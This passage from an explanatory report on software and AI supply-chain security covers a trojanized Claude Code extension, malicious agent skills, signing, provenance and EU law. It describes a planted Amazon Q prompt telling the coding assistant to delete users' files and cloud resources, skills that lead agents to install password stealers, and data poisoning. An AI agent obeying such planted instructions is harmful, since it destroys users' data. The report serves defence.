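The cache sits between Open VSX and the user. Open VSX never held the malicious copies, so its scans could not have found them, and the attacker did not need Anthropic's publishing account. The attack began with training data, though nobody had poisoned it. Session records from a coding assistant can easily contain secrets, and a company that gives the records to a training supplier also gives away the secrets unless it removes them first.

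Fireworks disclosed two breaches that October. It discovered the first on 6 October, and *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the thieves took customers' account information and secrets. If those secrets included Cursor's key, the attacker or a buyer of the key may have had more than three weeks to work on reaching the marketplace. Cursor has not published a date for the theft.

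The extension ran its malicious code as soon as it loaded. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) cites OpenSourceMalware's finding that the attacker had inserted 66 lines ahead of the genuine code. Their main purpose was to let the attacker log in through SSH, a standard service for controlling a computer remotely. Cursor's *Security notice* describes what happened on most Windows and Mac computers:

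| What the code tried to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Send details of the computer and its user to the attacker | Worked |
| Add the attacker's key to those accepted for remote login | Worked |
| Turn on the remote-login service | Usually failed |
| Install scripts that keep trying to connect to the attacker's server | Worked, but the attacker could not log in through the connection |

Turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which an editor and its extensions normally lack. Some developers turn on remote login themselves, so the missing rights would not have protected them, but the errors Cursor found in the malicious code might have.

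The code sent the attacker details that included the user's name, the computer's public network address and the email address in the Git settings. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables, which are settings that programs often use to store passwords. It sent only names containing words such as "KEY" or "TOKEN". An attacker can't log in with these names, but can learn from them which cloud services the developer uses and whether the computer is worth attacking again.

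Cursor says at most 5,000 users were affected. That figure counts people who requested the cached versions that day, so fewer computers may have been infected. There is no published count of computers the attacker entered. Microsoft confirmed that its own extension marketplace and the npm package for Claude Code were unaffected (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*).

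Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313 and gave two hashes for the malicious files. The next day Cursor added version 2.1.312 and corrected the list of hashes. *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese text of the updated notice, lists four hashes, only one of which was in the original. A company that searched its computers only on the first day could have missed three of the four files. Cursor's simpler test, which looks for the attacker's login key, did not depend on the version number, but a user with version 2.1.312 had no reason to run it until the correction.

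Removing the extension does not remove the scripts or the login key, which are separate from it. Cursor advises affected users to disconnect the computer, remove both, and consider rebuilding it. They should also use a different computer to replace every password and key the affected one could reach.

### Text that turns the assistant against its user

In July 2025, an attacker tried to make Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant for VS Code, do damage itself. The assistant had almost a million installations. Amazon found that the attacker had used an access token with excessive rights in its build system to add code to the project's public repository. The release process then included this code in version 1.84.0.

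The added code was supposed to start Amazon's command-line assistant with a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error kept the code from running and that no customer's systems changed. It withdrew the version and released 1.85.0.

The incident therefore does not show whether the assistant would have followed the instructions. But the method needs very little malicious code, because the assistant already has permission to delete files and the attacker only has to write a prompt telling it to do so. A scanner that looks for known malware might miss the attack, because it would find only an ordinary command and a paragraph of English.

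Malicious skills have appeared in larger numbers. In early 2026, Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public store for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. It found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious and linked 335 of those to a single campaign. The skills looked useful but came with instructions to install a "prerequisite" first, which on Macs was a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

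These figures count skills, and one person can upload hundreds, so they don't measure the number of victims. OpenClaw is also a general-purpose agent, and the share of malicious skills may be lower in stores for coding assistants. Still, the campaign needed only a user who followed the setup instructions, or an agent with permission to follow them unaided. It did not depend on any flaw in the agent.

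### When a reviewed version is only a label

A company can review a plugin and allow only the reviewed version, but this works only if the coding assistant verifies that the files it receives match that version. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a weakness in which several assistants accepted plugins pinned to a reviewed version without making this check.

Suppose a security engineer at the router company approves one version of a code-formatting plugin, and the company's settings specify that each assistant should fetch that version. If the assistant does not check that the files it receives match those the engineer approved, anyone who can alter the download can substitute different files, and the settings would still show the approved version.

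The remedy is to pin the whole plugin to a hash recorded at review. The same check would have exposed the copies on Cursor's cache if the recorded hash came from Anthropic or Open VSX rather than from the cache. But the hash does not cover a remote tool server or code that a script downloads later. The engineer would have to reject such components or also approve the server's owner.

### Publishers, approved lists and permissions

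A verified-publisher badge helps against impostors, but it did not protect users of the Claude Code extension or Amazon Q, where the publisher's name was genuine. A real identity also does not guarantee good conduct. JetBrains, which has a marketplace for its programming editors, tells users that its Verified Vendor badge confirms that a publisher's profile is authentic. That is a much weaker assurance than a review of the code.

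JetBrains gave that reminder after a campaign that would also have fooled many careful users. Makari, in *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys*, found at least 15 malicious plugins from seven publisher accounts, with nearly 70,000 installations in total. The plugins worked as advertised, offering chat, code review and bug finding. To use them, a developer had to enter a key for a paid AI service, and the plugin sent a copy to the attacker.

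The earliest versions dated from the end of October 2025, and JetBrains told anyone who had used the plugins before 17 June 2026 to take action, so waiting a few days before installing one would not have helped. An engineer who approved a plugin because it worked well in a trial would have missed the theft. Reading the code or monitoring which servers the plugin contacted would have been more likely to reveal it.

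An approved list is still worth having because it limits how many add-ons someone has to examine. The router company might allow ten extensions and keep copies of the approved versions on its own server. Someone could feasibly read the code of the small ones. For a large one such as Claude Code, the company would realistically check that its copy matches the publisher's release and otherwise trust the publisher.

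Restricted permissions limited the attack in the Cursor incident, since most users' editors could not turn on remote login. Requiring administrator rights protects the operating system, but code running under an ordinary user account can still read that user's files. An extension runs with the editor's permissions, so confining it means running the whole editor in a sandbox with few credentials. A sandbox would not have protected the stolen AI keys, because the developer had deliberately given them to the plugin. Giving each add-on its own key with a low spending cap would reduce the loss and let the developer identify which add-on had leaked a key.

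### Automatic updates

Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so a developer who had installed the genuine Claude Code extension months earlier could have received the malicious copy without doing anything.

If 10,000 editors each check for updates once a day, at times spread evenly over the 24 hours, a malicious release that stays online for 11 hours reaches about 4,600 of them. If the marketplace removes it after one hour, it reaches about 400. Automatic updating also delivers a fix for a dangerous flaw to all 10,000 within a day, while people who update by hand may take weeks. Marketplaces can also disable software remotely, as JetBrains did with the 15 malicious plugins.

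A three-day waiting period would keep most short-lived malicious releases away from the router company. However, the period normally starts on the day a version first appears. An attacker who can replace files on a cache, as in the Cursor incident, could tamper with a month-old version, and the waiting period would not block it. The company therefore needs the hash check as well.

For add-ons that can run code, the company would do best to turn off automatic updates and assign someone to move approved versions onto its server each week. As with packages, security fixes should skip the wait. If nobody has time for this, leaving automatic updates on is probably safer than letting the add-ons go out of date.

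Updating an extension does not undo an infection. Anthropic released a clean version, 2.1.314, several hours after the malicious copies appeared, but installing it left the attacker's login key and scripts in place. A developer whose editor installed a malicious copy and then the clean version that day would have seen only the clean version number in the evening. The developer's company should therefore log which version each computer installed and when, and store the log where extensions cannot alter it.

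## Signatures, provenance records and legal duties

A recorded hash reveals a changed file only if the hash came from a trustworthy source. A publisher can vouch for the hashes with a digital signature, which anyone who receives the files can check. Other records describe how a file was built or what it contains.

### Signing and verifying a model

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and works as follows:

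1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file.
4. The user's software recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.
5. It checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is the one the user expected. Only then should it load the model.

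If an attacker changes one weight, the file no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also changes the manifest, the signature no longer matches it.

Publishers can sign with their own secret key, but someone may steal it. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the user's software checks this certificate and confirms that a public log contains the signature.

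Anyone can get a valid signature in their own name, so the last step is essential. The account that published PoisonGPT under a misspelled name could have added a valid signature of its own. IBM's *Signature verification* page therefore tells users of its Granite models to check for a specific IBM email address and login service. The router company should get these details from the developer's website, because a counterfeit repository could list the counterfeiter's identity.

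The signature also has to cover the whole model folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and settings. An attacker can then change a chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing every file and checking the signature each time the model runs would close this gap.

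*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes two further mistakes. The first is accepting a model whose signature is missing, which lets an attacker who controls the storage bypass the check by deleting the signature. The servers must refuse to start if the signature is missing or the check itself crashes. The second is checking only who signed the model, which lets the attacker substitute an older model from the same publisher, perhaps one with a known flaw. The servers also have to check the model's name and version, or accept only a model that matches one recorded hash.

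Speed is not a good reason to skip the hashing. In the same study, downloading a 140-gigabyte model took 37 minutes. Hashing it afterwards added 20 minutes, but hashing it during the download added less than 0.1%.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its own catalogue, and IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, although it still calls model signing experimental. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically during upload. Automatic signing is convenient for publishers, but an attacker who took over a publisher's account would presumably get a valid signature too.

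Fewer organisations seem to have automated signature checking. *Cold-Start*'s author has proposed building it into KServe, a widely used system for running models, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026. Red Hat offers an add-on that verifies signatures, but only where an operator has set it up. There appears to be no published figure for how many users verify the models they download.

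Many users cannot verify the file they run, because laboratories sign the original weights and not other people's compressed versions. In principle, a user could compress the signed original again and compare hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most popular repositories of GGUF files and found that none recorded enough about the original conversion to do this reliably.

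Liu and Tsai recreated seven of the eight files they tried, which came from four repositories, but only after working out a compiler setting and the precision used for each table of weights. Using just the information on the model's page, they could recreate only one.

A signature from the person who compressed the model would identify them but wouldn't prove that they compressed it faithfully. The router company could instead download the signed original and compress it itself. The company would still have to test the compressed file for behaviour that appears only after compression.

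### Build provenance

Build provenance is a signed statement that ties a file's hash to a description of how the file was built. The in-toto format defines the general structure of such statements (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026), and the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) standard uses this structure for software builds. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record identifies the build system and includes the build instructions, settings and dependency hashes. Registries such as npm and PyPI can publish these records, called attestations, alongside a package.

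The router company could accept a package only if its provenance record lists the project's usual repository and workflow. A stranger who registers a private package's name on a public registry could not produce such a record, and neither could a thief who has only a stolen publishing password. But if the company checked only that a valid record exists, the stranger could get a package accepted with a record from their own repository.

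*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) criticises these records for not showing which registry delivered a file. That information can matter to an investigator, but two files with the same hash are identical wherever they came from.

SLSA also grades build systems. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the record. Level 3 adds isolation, so one build cannot influence another or access the signing credentials.

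An attack on 11 May 2026 showed why isolation matters. As part of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of web development libraries. As in the Ultralytics attack, an outsider's pull request altered a cache that the release workflow later used. The attackers' code then copied the workflow's temporary login token from memory and published the packages. The malicious packages had valid provenance that correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow.

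Several reports said the packages had Level 3 provenance. SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard, replied that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2 and that a Level 3 system would have prevented the cache attack. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its explanation is convincing because the attack depended on two workflows sharing a cache.

Isolation would not have helped in June, when an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the attacker added malicious code to several projects without review. Red Hat's build system then turned this code into at least 32 packages with valid provenance. The security company Harness describes the same problem in ChainDrop, a later npm worm.

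SLSA's Source Track records whether a code change went through the required review, so a company could reject a release that lacks this evidence. This might have stopped the Red Hat packages. An independent rebuild from source would have exposed the TanStack packages but not Red Hat's, because the rebuild would have started from the same malicious code as the original build.

Both workflow runs that published malicious packages in the TanStack attack ended in failure. SLSA estimates that a simple alert for such failures would also have revealed the attack within minutes.

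### Inventories of software, models and datasets

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of a product's components, commonly in SPDX or CycloneDX format. After the LiteLLM attack, a company with current SBOMs could have searched them for the two malicious versions instead of asking every team. An SBOM does not show whether a listed component is safe.

AI inventories also cover models and datasets, but publishers often leave out the information these inventories need. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. This score overstates completeness, because every inventory got 20 points for basic fields such as its own version number. The section on training data, limitations and risks was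 only 19.5% complete on average.

Only 39% of these inventories named a dataset. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that an even smaller share, 7.1% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models, declared their training data. The share was probably lower because the sample included many little-used models. A name alone is not enough to trace poisoned data, since a dataset can change while its name stays the same. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes how publishers can put a dataset's hash in a signed record, which would let users detect later changes.

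Inventories are little help in investigating a coding assistant because, as *Agentic process evidence* notes, they do not record which session introduced a change or whether a person reviewed it. To find out, the router company would need to keep the assistant's session logs, after removing any passwords.

### Six attacks on the router company

The table applies these checks to one attack at each of the router company's six handoffs.

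| Handoff and attack | Stops it | Only records it | Misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collecting data:** the publisher of the customer-service dialogues poisons them and signs them correctly | None of these checks | Signed manifest, which identifies the version and its publisher | Signature and hash checks |
| **Choosing a base model:** a lookalike account publishes an altered model under its own signature | Signature check against the real developer's identity | Inventory with the model's hash | Signature check that accepts any signer |
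| **Installing packages:** a thief uploads a malicious release with a stolen password | Rule that requires provenance from the project's usual workflow | Inventory of installed versions | Comparison with the registry's own hash |
| **Writing code:** someone changes the template's instruction file after review | Comparison with the hash recorded at review | The assistant's session log | Software inventory |
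| **Building:** an attacker alters the cache of the company's genuine build system | Isolated builds, or comparison with an independent rebuild | Level 2 provenance | Signature on the finished product |
| **Deploying:** an intruder replaces the model with an older signed version | Recorded hash of the intended version | Log of the hashes that the servers load | Check of the signer alone |

The signature on the poisoned dialogues proves that they are exactly what the publisher released. The company would have to screen the data or test the trained model to find the poison. Once someone discovers the poisoning, the company can use the signed manifest to identify every model it trained on that version of the data.

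The rule for packages works only if the project normally publishes provenance records. The company has to record a hash of the instruction file and not just a version label. Relying on a version label alone was the weakness in Plugin4Shell.

The company must also sign its own model, because the original developer's signature no longer matches after fine-tuning. The new signature can protect the model on its way to the rented servers.

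### The costs of requiring provenance everywhere

If every project supplied provenance, a missing record would be a clear warning. Rejecting releases without a record would probably have blocked the last two malicious Ultralytics releases but not the first two, which came from the genuine build system.

The work a small project must do to produce provenance records depends on its tools. Level 2 provenance is fairly easy for a project that already uses a supported build system. Level 3 takes more work. On GitHub, developers currently have to use a shared workflow instead of writing their own, and according to SLSA, they must then trust whoever controls that workflow. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* cites research showing that developers' willingness to sign software depends heavily on how well signing fits their existing tools. Unpaid maintainers may well refuse to rebuild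 their release process to meet someone else's security policy.

Provenance records also create work for users, and according to SLSA, few organisations can check every record for all their dependencies. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier check the records and publish one signed summary, but users then depend on the verifier.

A few people could provide most of the provenance records for compressed models. The 198 repositories in Liu and Tsai's study came from 61 publishers. Only 19 of the model pages named the exact release of the conversion software, and 18 of those used templates from two publishers. If the conversion software recorded its own version and settings in each file, publishers would not have to add them.

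A more serious objection is that provenance can give false assurance. An engineer who sees valid provenance on a new release may skip the waiting period or the malware scan. The TanStack and Red Hat packages would both have passed the provenance check, so that engineer would have been worse off than a colleague who ignored provenance and waited three days.

The router company could require provenance records from projects that already publish them, and block an update if its record is missing. For everything else, an engineer could examine one version and sign the company's copy. The company's build system and servers could then check that signature automatically, even if the publisher signs nothing.

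### Who must act under EU law

Two EU laws are relevant, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Neither requires a particular signing or provenance system.

| Duty | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Manufacturers of digital products | 11 September 2026 |
| Check third-party components | Manufacturers of digital products | 11 December 2027 |
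| Have a security policy and report some incidents | Organisations that support open-source projects ("stewards") | 11 December 2027 |
| Protect high-risk AI systems against poisoning | Providers of systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Protect high-risk AI systems against poisoning | Providers of systems covered by EU product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |

**The Cyber Resilience Act** covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, including routers, so the router company already has reporting duties if it sells there. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

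According to the law firm Freshfields, an incident is severe if it has led or could lead to malicious code in the product or on a user's systems. A trojanized package in the router's software would qualify. The theft of a password that lets someone publish router updates probably would too. A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to classify because it contains no malicious code, but it might qualify if it could affect the product's ability to protect sensitive data or functions.

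From December 2027, manufacturers must also take care when choosing third-party components. OSADL's *Who is responsible for CRA compliance of third-party or Open Source components* (2026) explains that this includes open-source components. They will also need a software inventory that covers at least the product's direct dependencies. An inventory limited to those could miss a package like LiteLLM, which FutureSearch received as a dependency of a plugin.

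These duties apply to the routers and the software they need to work. The Act probably doesn't cover a support assistant on the company's website unless one of the routers' functions depends on it.

Open-source developers have broad exemptions. The European Commission states that the Act does not treat free software as commercial if its makers earn nothing from it, and that people who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under it. Making code public does not by itself exempt a project. For example, Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that guidance from July 2026 counts paid enterprise editions as commercial activity.

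Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that give open-source projects lasting support. They have lighter duties than manufacturers and, according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*, are exempt from the Act's administrative fines. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page, manufacturers must already report incidents, but stewards do not have to yet. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page is therefore too broad in telling "all entities" to report now. It is also unclear who counts as a steward. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the guidance does not exempt organisations that give a project only incidental support.

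The Act may eventually make it easier for small projects to supply provenance. Under the provision reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software*, the Commission can set up voluntary programmes for assessing open-source software. Users and other third parties could carry out the assessments, so maintainers would not have to do all the work.

The AI Act addresses poisoning directly, but only for high-risk systems. Article 15(5) (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires these systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data and model poisoning. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, which leaves providers considerable room for judgment. An open-source licence does not exempt a high-risk system.

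The rules for many of these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

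The router company's assistant answers support questions, so it is very unlikely to be high-risk. If the company adapted the same base model to rank job applicants, Article 15(5) would apply to that system from December 2027, and the company would need to show how it had dealt with the risk of a poisoned dataset or base model.
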